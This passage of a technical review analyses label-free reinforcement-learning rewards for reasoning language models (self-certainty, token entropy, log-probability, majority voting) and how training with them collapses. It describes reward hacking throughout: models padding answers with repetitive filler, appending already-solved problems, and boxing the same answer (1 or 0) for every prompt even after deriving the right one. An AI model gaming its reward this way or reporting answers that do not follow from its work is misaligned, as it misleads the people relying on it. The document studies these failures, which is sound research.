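| Raw probability | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ | *Confidence Is All You Need* |
| Semantic-cluster share | $\lvert C(y)\rvert / G$ | EMPO |

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which replaces the correctness reward in GRPO with self-certainty and changes nothing else. The self-certainty measure comes from earlier work on picking the best of several responses.

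The log-probability rewards depend on which token the model sampled, while self-certainty and token entropy depend only on the distribution it sampled from. Suppose a model answers a true-or-false question with a single token and gives "true" a probability of 0.7. Under a log-probability reward, "true" gets −0.36 and "false" gets −1.20, so training favours "true". Under the entropy reward, both answers get −0.61, and under self-certainty they also get equal rewards, so neither reward gives any gradient. In longer responses, leaving aside the division by length, these two rewards favour a token only if it lowers the entropy, or raises the self-certainty, of the distributions for later tokens.

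The last row of the table is the agreement reward of EMPO, from *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*. $C(y)$ is the cluster of rollouts that share the meaning of $y$, and $G$ is the number of rollouts. Regular expressions sort the rollouts into clusters for mathematics. A small language model can sort free-form answers, which extends voting to questions without a short final answer. The paper reports that EMPO raised the base model Qwen2.5-7B from 32.1% to 50.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test.

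EMPO also guards against gaming by training only on prompts whose group of rollouts has a semantic entropy between a lower and an upper threshold. The upper threshold removes prompts whose answers are so scattered that the largest cluster is uninformative, and the lower one removes prompts on which the model is already nearly unanimous. With seven rollouts, the number used for mathematics, a unanimous group has an entropy of 0 and a six-to-one split has 0.41 nats. A lower threshold below 0.41 therefore removes only unanimous groups, which produce no reward gradient anyway. Neither threshold can distinguish a wrong majority of moderate size from a right one, because five wrong answers and two right ones have the same entropy as the reverse.

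### Certainty within a rollout and agreement between rollouts

The expected log-probability of a sequence is $-H(Y\mid X)$, the negative of the response's total entropy. A consensus reward acts only on the entropy of the final answer, $H(A \mid X)$, while the log-probability reward acts on the total entropy, which comes almost entirely from uncertainty about wording and method. For example, a 1,000-token solution with an average entropy of 0.3 nats per token has a total entropy of 300 nats. If 32 final answers were equally likely, the answer entropy would be 3.5 nats, or about 1% of the total.

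A group of rollouts can therefore show high certainty without any agreement, or the reverse. Ten rollouts may reach ten different answers, with the model 99% confident in the last tokens of each, because every answer follows from the reasoning before it. Ten rollouts may also take unpredictable routes to the same answer, earning full consensus reward but poor confidence scores.

Prabhudesai and colleagues measured the correlation between accuracy and confidence for various subsets of a response's tokens. The correlation was highest for the last few tokens, especially those of the final answer, and low for early tokens. RENT nevertheless averages over the whole response, so most of its reward comes from tokens where confidence is a poor indicator of whether the answer is right.

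A consensus reward gives no gradient once a group is unanimous, but a confidence reward almost always does. Confidence scores are almost never exactly equal, and GRPO divides their differences from the group mean by their standard deviation. Eight rollouts with average token entropies between 0.100 and 0.101 nats therefore get advantages as large as eight rollouts spread the same way between 0.1 and 1. As a result, a model that has become very confident on a prompt keeps receiving full-size updates for tiny differences in confidence.

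### A common form

He and colleagues write most of these rewards as a cross-entropy between two distributions:

$$r(x,y) = \psi\!\left(\frac{\sigma}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I} H(q^i, \pi^i)\right), \qquad H(q,\pi) = -\sum_v q(v)\log \pi(v).$$

Here $\pi^i$ is a distribution of the model and $q^i$ is an anchor, the distribution it is compared with. The set $I$ contains either every token position or only the final answer. The sign $\sigma$ is −1 if the reward pulls the model towards the anchor and +1 if it pushes the model away. The function $\psi$ is increasing.

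At the token level, an anchor with all its weight on the sampled token has a cross-entropy of $-\log p_t(y_t)$, and a negative sign turns this into the average log-probability. Multiplying by the length and exponentiating gives the raw probability. If the anchor is the model's own distribution, the cross-entropy becomes the ordinary entropy, and the same sign gives negative token entropy. Self-certainty is the only one of the group with a positive sign. Its anchor is the uniform distribution, and its reward grows with the distance from it. (The table of instances in the paper adds $\log|V|$, where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, although the correct formula subtracts it. The constant has no effect on advantages.)

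At the answer level, anchoring on the rollout's own answer makes the reward equal to that answer's probability, as in EMPO. Sharpening the answer distribution until the leading answer has all of the probability turns this into the majority reward.

The form is useful for sorting the rewards, but it doesn't prove everything He and colleagues conclude from it. They argue that every reward with a negative sign and a sharp anchor gives a higher reward to a more probable response, and that this leads to a deterministic policy. The first claim is true of raw probability but not of average log-probability, which is one of the five rewards they train with. A 10-token response with an average log-probability of −0.2 has a total of −2, while a 100-token response with an average of −0.1 has a total of −10. The short response is about 3,000 times as probable, but the long one earns the higher reward.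 Training on average log-probability therefore moves probability towards text that is predictable per token, which may not be text the model was likely to write.

### Self-certainty is not entropy

The negative entropy of a distribution $p$ equals $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel U)$ up to a constant, where $U$ is the uniform distribution. Self-certainty is $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \parallel p)$. The two divergences differ only in the order of their arguments, but they are not interchangeable, as an example with a four-token vocabulary shows.

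| Probabilities of the four tokens | Entropy (bits) | Self-certainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.14 | 1.84 |
| 0.4999, 0.4999, 0.0001, 0.0001 | 1.00 | 5.14 |
| 0.499999, 0.499999, 0.000001, 0.000001 | 1.00 | 8.47 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.24 | 2.99 |

In the middle rows, the model splits most of its probability almost evenly between two tokens, and the probability of the others shrinks toward zero. Entropy stays near 1 bit, while self-certainty grows without limit. The two measures can even rank distributions in opposite orders. In the last row, the model puts nearly all its probability on one token. That distribution is the most certain of the five by entropy, but by self-certainty it ranks below both of the nearly even splits above it.

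The reason is that self-certainty averages $\log p(v)$ over the vocabulary with equal weight for each token, so tokens the model would practically never sample dominate it. A language model computes a score $z_v$ for every token and obtains probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling. In these terms,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \parallel p) = \log\sum_v e^{z_v} - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_v z_v - \log|V|.$$

The first term is a smooth version of the highest score, and the second is the average score. Self-certainty is therefore high whether one token or several score far above the average. A model can earn a high self-certainty reward while still spreading probability over several plausible continuations, whereas the entropy reward reaches its maximum only when a single token has all the probability.

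Prabhudesai and colleagues describe Intuitor as mode-seeking and RENT as mode-covering. These labels come from problems where one distribution is fitted to another, and they poorly describe rewards that push a distribution away from uniform.

### Accuracy before the collapse

In short runs, the choice of reward makes little difference. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several rewards and reported these accuracies in percent. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems, and GPQA contains hard science questions. The format reward depends only on whether the answer is in the right format.

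| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 90.6 | 76.2 | 42.3 | 11.0 | 31.1 |
| Format only | 91.3 | 77.4 | 45.8 | 15.6 | 33.8 |
| Random 0 or 1 | 91.0 | 77.4 | 45.9 | 15.6 | 34.2 |
| Majority vote | 93.3 | 82.2 | 52.1 | 17.2 | 34.6 |
| Self-certainty | 92.9 | 78.3 | 52.5 | 20.0 | 33.7 |
| Negative token entropy | 91.1 | 82.3 | 51.8 | 27.0 | 36.5 |

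They conclude that RENT is best on average, but its lead comes from AIME, which has only 30 problems. Over the other four tests, majority voting averages 65.6% and RENT 65.4%. For every test except GSM8K, they trained on the test questions themselves, so the table mostly measures how well each reward adapts a model to a known set of unlabelled questions. Judging by the format row, formatting alone could account for about half of self-certainty's average improvement over the untrained model on GSM8K, AMC, AIME and GPQA.

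Zhao and colleagues compared the rewards by training models on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. The small base model Qwen2.5-3B scored 54.4% on MATH500 before training, 63.6% after training with either a ground-truth or a majority-vote reward, and 61.2% with self-certainty. But on LiveCodeBench, a programming test very different from the training data, self-certainty raised the score from 9.3% to 15.3%, while the other two rewards lowered it to about 8.5%.

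Zhao and colleagues attribute the gain on code to rewarding the whole reasoning process instead of the final answer. Their own test of the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, makes this less convincing for LiveCodeBench, where the model has to write programs. The 15.3% score came with a penalty coefficient of 0.005. The score was 9.0% with a coefficient of 0.0001 and 8.1% with no penalty, which is below the untrained model. The penalty mattered less on CRUXEval-O, where the model has to predict a given program's output. Self-certainty raised the score there from 23.6% to 39.0% even with no penalty, compared with 34.1% for the ground-truth reward.

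The gains from self-certainty also came very early. After 10 training steps, the 3B model scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on mathematics. At the end of training, it scored 79.2% and 61.2%. With the ground-truth reward, the scores rose between the same two points, from 75.8% to 82.6% on GSM8K and from 59.6% to 63.6% on mathematics. The declines under self-certainty are small, but training beyond step 10 did not improve this model's accuracy on either test.

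### How each reward fails

He et al. ran the most direct comparison of how these rewards fail. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, with each of five rewards: majority voting, self-certainty, negative token entropy, average log-probability and raw probability. They tuned the settings separately for each reward and trained for one pass through the data, roughly 270 steps.

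Rewarding raw probability made the answers too short. A solution's probability is the product of its token probabilities, none of which exceeds 1, so an extra token can never raise the reward. If two solutions of 200 and 220 tokens both have an average log-probability of −0.3 per token, the shorter one is $e^{6}$, or about 400, times as probable. The shortest rollouts in a group therefore get nearly all of the reward, and a model trained this way leaves out its reasoning.

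Negative token entropy and average log-probability produced repetition. Dividing by length removes the penalty on long answers, but it also lets a model raise its average by adding predictable filler. For example, if a 300-token solution has an average entropy of 0.3 nats and the model then repeats itself for 700 tokens at 0.01 nats each, the average falls to 0.097 nats. The reward improves by two thirds, with the answer unchanged. Repetition is the easiest filler to produce because a passage that has already occurred several times is very easy to continue. These rewards should also discourage words such as "wait" or "however", because the text after them can often go several ways. A model that stops reconsidering its steps therefore looks more confident under these rewards, even if reconsidering would have caught a mistake.

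Majority voting and self-certainty degraded most slowly, and neither collapsed within the 270 steps. The majority-voting formula explains that method's slow decline well. Its reward depends only on the final answer, so making a response longer or shorter earns nothing in itself, and the gradient disappears on prompts where all the sampled answers agree.

The explanation for self-certainty is weaker. He and colleagues suggest that moving away from a uniform distribution is less aggressive than maximizing probability directly. But self-certainty is also an average over tokens, so confident filler should raise it as it does the other averages. One difference is that a perfectly predictable token earns the maximum under the entropy reward, while its reward under self-certainty still depends on how low the model scores the rest of the vocabulary. Repeated text therefore doesn't necessarily score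 higher than ordinary reasoning. No experiment in the paper tests either explanation.

The tuning runs suggest a simpler explanation, which is that self-certainty may look stable over 270 steps because it hardly changes the model, whatever its long-run optimum is. When He and colleagues varied the number of rollouts, models trained on self-certainty neither collapsed nor improved much, whereas 16 or more rollouts hastened collapse with the three other confidence rewards. Changing the mini-batch size also had little effect with self-certainty, although that setting caused the fastest failures elsewhere.

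Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern of lengths with other models. Rewarding sequence log-probability quickly shortened Qwen2.5-3B's answers and lowered their accuracy. Rewarding average log-probability made Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers too long, and training then became unstable. After a few updates with the entropy reward, the 1.5B model produced the same character for every prompt. The printed formula for this reward has the wrong sign and would reward higher entropy, but given this outcome, they almost certainly rewarded lower entropy. On the 3B model, the entropy and self-certainty rewards reached similar peak accuracy. Over two passes through the data, accuracy then declined steadily with the entropy reward but held with self-certainty.

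These collapses seem hard to reconcile with RENT, which uses the same entropy reward and reports gains on all six of its models. The starting models probably account for much of the difference. In RENT, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained only models that had already learned to follow instructions. Zhao and colleagues' 1.5B model was a base model that often repeated itself before training began, and they had predicted that the entropy reward would reinforce the repetition.

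### Does scoring with the current policy prevent gaming?

Zhao and colleagues write that self-certainty prevents reward exploitation as long as the current policy does the scoring. As evidence, they compare two runs. In one, a frozen copy of the base model computed the self-certainty of each rollout. Around step 100, the policy learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. Response length jumped and accuracy collapsed. In the other, the policy scored its own rollouts with its current weights, and training remained stable.

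The exploit works because the formula takes an average, and an already solved problem is easy text that raises it. It is less clear why a current scorer should close the loophole, since easy text is easy for the current model too. For log-probability rewards, theory even favors a frozen scorer. With a frozen scorer and a KL penalty, the optimum keeps some variety, whereas updating both the scorer and the reference compounds the sharpening at every round. No comparable result exists for self-certainty, so the theory neither supports nor refutes the claim that a current scorer closes the loophole.

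The appendix to the same paper contains a counterexample. When Zhao and colleagues trained 7B and 14B models, their original recipe caused what they call severe behavioral collapse at the start of training. The 7B model solved the given problem and then went on to an unrelated one, a habit that predated training and grew stronger as it continued. This closely resembles the exploit from the frozen-scorer run, even though here the current policy was doing the scoring. The researchers stabilized training with a simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more rollouts per problem.

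The method was also sensitive to the learning rate. On the 7B model, a rate of $3\times10^{-6}$ led to a short rise and then a decline, while $1\times10^{-6}$ was stable. For the smaller models, the paper gives a rate of $3\times10^{-5}$ in the main text but $3\times10^{-6}$ in the hyperparameter table. Its values for the KL coefficient also differ by a factor of ten. Both settings affect stability, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess which values produced the result.

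Another experiment kept the same reward but changed how it was optimized. Intuitor treats self-certainty as a fixed number attached to each finished rollout and makes rollouts with high numbers more probable. Zhao and colleagues also tried using negative self-certainty as a loss, so that gradients flow through the measure itself. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. The formula above explains the difference, because the derivative of self-certainty with respect to a token's score is $p(v) - 1/|V|$. Direct optimization therefore raises the score of every token with above-average probability and lowers all the others, on any text and with no upper limit, so the model can become more certain without writing anything different. With the policy gradient, the model has to find responses with higher self-certainty than the others sampled, which is slower and harder to exploit. This advantage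 comes from the policy gradient and would be the same with a frozen scorer.

Some evidence suggests that confidence stays informative in these short runs. After training with Intuitor, self-certainty distinguished correct from incorrect MATH500 answers better than it did after training with ground-truth rewards, even though the model had become more confident overall. A collapsing model would probably lose this distinction. However, the main runs lasted only 58 steps for the small models and 117 for the larger ones.

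Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, that feedback becomes more open to miscalibration, correlated errors and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence. By that measure, the current policy is a worse judge than a frozen copy, because its errors change together with those of the rollouts it scores. But because the frozen copy never changes, the policy can keep searching throughout training for outputs that the copy overrates.

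Later results leave the claim about prevention unproven for long runs. He and colleagues scored rollouts with the current policy in all their experiments, and nearly every reward and setting they tried eventually failed. They cite *No Free Lunch* among earlier papers that reported reward hacking or collapse with such rewards. Self-certainty was a partial exception in their experiments because it did not collapse within one pass. In an extended run with majority voting, their most stable configuration failed only after about 1,000 steps, nearly nine times the length of the longest main run with Intuitor.

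## When does training end in the same answer to every question?

A model earns full consensus reward if it always gives the same answer to a given prompt, whether or not that answer differs between prompts. Shafayat and colleagues expect long training to end in one answer to every prompt, especially when agreeing is easier than solving the problems. With 32 prompts and 100 possible answers, there are $100^{32}$ ways to give each prompt a fixed answer, and only 100 of them use the same answer throughout. All of them earn the same reward, so for training to end in one of those 100, something in the learning process must favour them.

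The convergence theorem for majority voting doesn't explain why a model would give the same answer to every question, because it treats each prompt separately. The same is true of a similar proposition that Zhang and colleagues call "Model Collapse" and use to explain why accuracy falls in long runs. Convergence on each prompt would leave accuracy at the level of the initial majority vote, which is usually higher than where the model started. For accuracy to fall almost to zero, training on some prompts has to change the answers to others.

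In its review of earlier work, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) lists collapse, reinforcement of the model's own preferences, and loss of the correct answer under a wrong consensus as separate problems, and cites different papers for each.

### Collapse on the DAPO problems

The clearest case of a constant answer comes from Shafayat and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the roughly 17,000 DAPO problems and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC during training. At first, accuracy rose about as fast as with a ground-truth reward. It peaked between steps 400 and 600, at about twice the untrained model's accuracy and 75% of what the ground-truth run eventually reached. Then it fell on all three tests, while the ground-truth run kept improving.

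As accuracy fell, the self-assigned reward suddenly rose, and so did the KL divergence from the base model, averaged over tokens. After 1,200 steps, the model ended its response to every prompt with a boxed 1. One response was the word "espionage", a dash and the boxed 1, and another had a string of slashes before the boxed 1. Before training, the model had answered the same prompts with ordinary step-by-step solutions, though some ran out of space before reaching an answer.

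The model can't have learned the answer 1 separately for each problem. At 16 prompts per step, a full pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 steps, so the model had seen only 6,400 to 9,600 problems when its accuracy peaked, and hardly any of them twice. Training on earlier batches must have made it answer 1 to prompts it had never seen.

Collapse was slower or absent on other datasets. On 12,000 problems from MATH, which are easier, it came only after more than two passes, or about 1,500 steps. On 919 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, ten passes produced no collapse. This is limited evidence of stability, because ten passes take only about 575 steps, and the DAPO run had barely started to decline by then. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO, stayed stable on MATH and gave mixed results on the AIME problems.

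### Random text before a fixed answer

Shafayat and colleagues describe the text before the boxed 1 as high in entropy and essentially random. This can happen because a consensus reward lowers answer entropy but leaves the tokens before the answer free to vary.

A random token raises average token entropy more when the response is short. Suppose a collapsed model picks its first token uniformly at random from 100,000 candidates, then always writes the same six tokens to give 1 as its boxed answer. The first token has 11.5 nats of entropy and the rest have none, so the average is 1.6 nats per token. A model that writes normal solutions with an average of 0.3 nats per token would look far more certain in a training log, although its answers might still vary.

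The random text can persist because the reward depends only on the final answer, but this doesn't explain where the text came from. The KL penalty discourages it only weakly. SRT multiplies the penalty by 0.001 before subtracting it from the reward, so if the penalty is summed over tokens, a seven-token response that is 10 nats per token away from the base model loses only 0.07 of a full reward of 1. The text may have appeared because normal reasoning tends to lead to an answer specific to the problem. Once 1 has become the majority answer, rollouts that start with something irrelevant may be more likely to end in 1, and many different irrelevant openings would work equally well. Nobody seems to have tested this.

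The collapse can also happen without random text. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) includes two rollouts from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science problems. The first problem is to make a sugar solution of a given concentration. The model correctly calculates that it needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, but gives 0 as its final answer. The second is to find the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a torque $\tau_0$ against a friction of $k\omega$. The model correctly derives $\tau_0/k$ but again answers 0, and both rollouts received the full reward of 1.

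So this model could still solve at least these two problems, but the answer it reported no longer followed from its reasoning. A reader who checked only the reasoning would find nothing wrong, and a token-entropy curve might look normal too, since most of the tokens belong to an ordinary solution. Token entropy fell in He and colleagues' majority-vote runs, whereas the text became random in SRT's collapse, so neither a rise nor a fall in entropy reliably shows that a model is giving the same answer to every question.

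### The number of training problems

If the collapse spreads across prompts, the number of prompts should matter. He et al. tested this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a majority reward on random subsets of DAPO. Every run lasted 600 steps with 32 problems per step, so the model saw each problem more often when the subset was smaller.

| Problems in the training set | Passes in 600 steps | Outcome |
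|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | stable |
| 128 | 150 | stable |
| 512 | about 38 | collapse |
| 2,048 | about 9 | collapse |
| 8,192 | about 2 | collapse |
| 16,384 | about 1 | collapse |

When the three smallest settings were repeated with three random seeds, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did. In the 32-problem runs, the model soon agreed with itself almost completely, while its true accuracy on the training problems stayed high.

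Because the number of steps was fixed, this is much better evidence than a comparison of whole datasets. The same group also trained for one pass on each of four datasets and saw clear reward hacking only on the two largest, with about 40,000 and 56,000 problems. But one pass over a larger dataset also means more updates, so the difference could be due to the number of problems, the length of training, or both.

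He and colleagues suggest that a small dataset leads to local overfitting, where the model becomes certain about a few problems but otherwise changes little. In support, they report a KL divergence from the starting model of only 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems, and about twice that on 512.

The divergence of 0.057 is almost certainly an average per token, although the paper's formula gives the divergence for complete responses. If the majority share on a prompt rises from 0.5 to nearly 1, the distribution of final answers alone moves by about $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, and the divergence over complete responses can't be smaller than that. A total of 0.057 would only be possible if the model had started with about 94% agreement. An average of 0.057 per token would come to 57 nats over a 1,000-token solution, so the small run did change the model considerably on its training prompts. The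 better evidence that the change was local is that accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 held up.

The small runs don't depend on correct pseudo-labels to stay stable. He and colleagues also picked 32 problems for which the base model's majority answer across 64 rollouts was wrong but had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps of training on these problems, the majority answer was still wrong on all 32, and the model was becoming increasingly certain of its mistakes. Yet its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved. The model must have learned something from the reward other than those answers, perhaps to finish its solutions in the right format, but the experiment doesn't show what.

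### Stable runs on test questions

TTRL trains on the test questions themselves, which usually means a small dataset. He and colleagues compared training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 with training on all of DAPO, each with 40 problems per step. On the AMC problems, the majority reward and the true accuracy rose together and then levelled off, and accuracy on AIME 2024 also improved. In the DAPO run, performance rose and then fell.

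Shafayat and colleagues also found no collapse when they trained on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. They write that the model's predictions still "degenerate to a single response for nearly every test prompt", while accuracy stays high. A single answer shared by all 30 problems couldn't score well, so these runs must have ended in the other kind of optimum, with a separate fixed answer for each question. The gains were modest compared with taking a majority vote of the untrained model, as one would expect if training mostly makes each majority answer permanent.

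### What the collapse measurements leave open

He et al. measured collapse by tracking reward accuracy, the share of rewards that match those an answer key would give, rather than by checking whether the model gave the same answer to every question. When comparing models, they define collapse as reward accuracy falling below 1%.

Such a low reward accuracy rules out the model having converged separately on each prompt. If every prompt had kept its initial majority answer, reward accuracy would have ended near the proportion of prompts on which that answer was right, which is well above 1% for any model that can solve some of the problems. A single answer shared by all prompts would be consistent with the low value. If the model answers 1 to everything, reward accuracy equals the proportion of problems whose correct answer is 1. Even if that proportion is 3%, reward accuracy will be zero on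 38% of batches of 32, because they contain no such problem. The runs could also have ended with several stock answers, or with wrong answers that still depend on the prompt. A constant answer is a plausible explanation, but only inspecting the final answers could confirm it.

With that caveat, the timing of collapse in the same experiments varied with the number of rollouts per prompt. For majority voting on DAPO, runs with 32 rollouts collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer stayed stable for the whole pass. More rollouts led to earlier collapse even though they give a more reliable vote, probably in part because small groups become unanimous sooner. If the model gives the majority answer 90% of the time, a group of eight is unanimous 43% of the time, and a unanimous group yields no reward gradient. A group of 32 is unanimous only 3% of the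 time, so nearly settled prompts keep pushing the model towards agreement.

The size of each update batch mattered even more. When the group updated the model separately for each prompt in a batch, instead of once for the whole batch, it collapsed within 20 steps. They attribute this to stale rewards, since the later updates use votes collected before the earlier updates changed the policy.

The starting model also made a large difference. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by about step 200, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been trained on a stronger model's worked solutions, kept its reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout. In two comparisons within model families, the smaller model lasted longer. Qwen3-1.7B-Base outlasted the 4B version, and a 3B OctoThinker model outlasted its 8B relative by about 40 steps. He et al. suggest that larger models are more sensitive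 to noisy rewards, though two pairs of models are weak evidence for a general rule.

### Why many prompts might favour one answer

Shafayat and colleagues conjecture that a model is more likely to end up giving every problem the same answer when it trains on a large dataset. On a small one, they suggest, the model soon reaches a stable majority answer for each problem, so the rewards within each group become equal and the gradient disappears before the model collapses to a single answer. On a large one, the model keeps meeting new problems on which it doesn't yet agree with itself. Always boxing the same number raises agreement on all of them, whereas learning the answer to one problem doesn't help with the next.

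A toy model shows how this could work. Let the score of answer $a$ on prompt $x$ be the sum of a part that belongs to this prompt and a part that all prompts share, $z_a(x) = u_a(x) + b_a$, and let the answer probabilities come from these scores in the usual way. Let $m(x)$ be the majority answer and $s(x)$ its share. One gradient step of size $\eta$ on the average majority share over $M$ prompts changes the score by

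$$\Delta z_a(x) = \frac{\eta}{M}\Big(g_a(x) + \sum_{x'} g_a(x')\Big), \qquad g_a(x) = s(x)\big(\mathbf 1[a = m(x)] - p(a \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the prompt's effect on itself, which shrinks as $M$ grows. The sum is the effect of all prompts on the shared part. If an answer leads on a fixed fraction of the prompts, the sum grows in proportion to $M$, so its effect after division by $M$ stays the same.

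Suppose the answer 1 leads on one prompt in 16, with a probability of 0.5. On every other prompt, 1 has a probability of 0.03, and the leader is an answer with a probability of 0.3 that occurs on no other prompt. With 32 prompts, a step raises the score of each of these other leaders by about $0.013\eta$ and the score of 1 by about $0.007\eta$, so the leaders pull ahead. With 512 prompts, each leader gains only about $0.0008\eta$ while 1 still gains about $0.007\eta$, so 1 catches up on every prompt where it was behind.

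Once the score of the answer 1 has gained $\log 10$, or 2.3, on a prompt's leading answer, 1 becomes the majority answer there, and training on that prompt starts to favor 1 as well. Each prompt that switches strengthens the shared push toward 1, so the last phase can be very fast. Easy problems take much longer to switch, because where the leader has a share of 0.9 and 1 has a probability of 0.001, the gain would have to be 6.8.

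The toy model's numbers are invented, it has no reasoning text, and a real language model doesn't divide so cleanly into shared and separate parameters. But it offers one explanation for why the jump is sudden, why training collapses on large datasets, and why it collapses sooner on hard ones. Shafayat and colleagues had also proposed the link with difficulty, arguing that a model abandons its earlier knowledge more readily when the problems are hard. Consistent with this, training did not collapse during three passes over the easiest third of DAPO. That subset has about 5,800 problems, and the run took about as many steps as one pass over the full set, so the number of problems can't be the only thing that matters.

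The 512-problem runs are hard to reconcile with the conjecture as stated. The model saw each of those problems about 38 times, so collapse does not require a constant supply of new prompts. A few hundred prompts seem to be enough if the model hasn't settled on answers to them in time.

### Experiments that could decide between explanations

Trainers can test whether a shared shortcut causes the collapse without a new training method. The easiest way is to pool the final answers from all prompts at each checkpoint, then plot the marginal answer entropy and the share of the most common answer. If a shared shortcut is the cause, that share should start to grow before accuracy falls, first on the prompts with the most scattered answers. If accuracy falls while the pooled answers stay varied, something else must be the cause.

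Another possible cause is the time between visits to the same prompt. He et al. used 32 problems per step, so the model sees every problem in a 32-problem set at each step, but sees each problem in a 512-problem set only once in 16 steps. In between, updates on other prompts can undo what it had settled on. Training on 512 problems with all 512 in every batch would remove this delay. If the run is stable, the delay was the problem. If it still collapses, the number of different prompts matters in itself.

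The most direct test of the conjecture would be to change the dataset mid-run. A model that has reached full agreement on 32 problems should start to drift towards the same answer to every problem after switching to thousands of new ones. A model that trains on a large set and switches to 32 problems shortly before its expected collapse should settle on a separate answer for each problem.

In the toy model, the stock answer is one that was already the top answer on many prompts. The two reported cases are consistent with this, since they ended with 1 and 0, which are common answers in mathematics and physics, but two cases are too few to confirm it. One test would be to repeat the SRT run on problems whose answers are never 1 and see whether the model settles on another number.

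### Trivial agreement in mathematics and code

An answer such as 0 has a further advantage on problems with free-form answers, because there is only one usual way to write it. One rollout may give the mass of sucrose as "68.4 g", another as "68.4 grams" and a third as "0.0684 kg". Unless the program that compares answers treats these as equal, it splits the vote among correct rollouts. If 20 of 32 correct rollouts write the answer one way and 12 another, the average reward is 0.63, while 32 rollouts that answer 0 get an average of 1. This effect would favor the collapse observed on science problems, but whether it contributed is a guess.

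Programs can agree without being right in more ways than final answers can. A program has no final answer to compare, so a consensus reward for code would require running all the sampled programs on the same inputs and rewarding those whose outputs match the most common ones. The cases that follow are illustrations, not reports of actual training runs.

Weak test inputs make wrong programs agree with correct ones. Suppose the task is finding the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list, and the test inputs are an empty list, a list with one number, and the list 1, 2, 3. A correct program returns 0, 1 and 3, and so does a program that just returns the length of the list. On the list 3, 1, 2, the correct program would return 2 and the other would return 3. Without such an input, the shorter program earns the same reward, and it is probably easier to write consistently.

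Programs can also be rewarded for failing in the same way. If the inputs are in the wrong format, every program may crash, and all of them get full reward if the comparison counts two crashes as equal outputs. The trainer can exclude crashes from the vote, much as SRT excludes rollouts with no readable answer. But a program that catches every error and returns 0 would still be counted, because its output looks like any other.

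The counterpart of the boxed 1 would be a program that ignores its input and returns the same default value for every task. Better test inputs help against the earlier failures by making different programs return different outputs, but they can't help here because 32 copies of the same program return the same output on any given input.

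## How does this differ from the entropy loss seen with correct rewards?

Models trained on mathematics with ground-truth rewards also lose most of their token entropy early in training, while their accuracy rises. Falling entropy therefore doesn't prove that a consensus reward has gone wrong, and some of the fall in a consensus run would probably happen with correct labels too. The consensus reward differs in that it favours the most likely answer on every prompt, and switches to another answer if that one becomes more likely.

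### When an update lowers entropy

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derived a condition for when training lowers entropy. If an update slightly changes the score $z_a$ that the model gives each option $a$, the entropy changes by

$$\Delta H \approx -\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log \pi(a),\, \Delta z_a\big).$$

In natural policy gradient, each score changes in proportion to the option's advantage, so $\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\log\pi(a), A(a))$ for a step of size $\eta$. *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the same result with $1/\beta$ as the step size. Entropy falls if options that are already likely tend to earn above-average rewards, and rises if unlikely options do. Cui and colleagues apply the formula to tokens. They report that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout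 training and matched the measured changes in entropy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) explains the idea using whole responses.

Applying the formula to final answers shows how the two kinds of reward differ. Suppose the reward is 1 for one answer $c$ and 0 for all others. The covariance is then $p_c(\log p_c + H)$, where $p_c$ is the probability of $c$ and $H$ is the entropy of the answer distribution for the prompt. Entropy falls if $p_c$ is above $e^{-H}$ and rises if it is below. In the earlier example, where the answers have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the threshold is 0.36.

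| Rewarded answer | Covariance | Effect on answer entropy |
|---|---|---|
| First (0.5) | +0.17 | falls |
| Second (0.3) | −0.05 | rises |
| Third (0.2) | −0.12 | rises |

A majority reward based on a large vote always rewards the most probable answer. Because min-entropy never exceeds Shannon entropy, that answer has a probability of at least $e^{-H}$, so the covariance is never negative. A ground-truth reward instead rewards the correct answer. If that is the third most probable answer, training raises the answer entropy until the correct answer has about a third of the probability, then lowers it. Both rewards would eventually bring the answer entropy on this prompt to zero, but the model would end up giving a different answer under each.

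### Does performance depend on entropy?

Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve to runs in which nobody intervened to keep entropy up:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b.$$

Here $R$ is the score on a test, $H$ is the token entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the run. The curve predicts a ceiling of $-a + b$, which the model reaches when its entropy falls to zero. According to a 2025 blog summary of *The Entropy Mechanism*, the runs covered eleven models from four families and three training algorithms, all without a KL penalty. The first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, used up 73% of the entropy and produced 76% of the final gain. A fit to the first 36 steps predicted scores over the next 200 with an error of about 1%.

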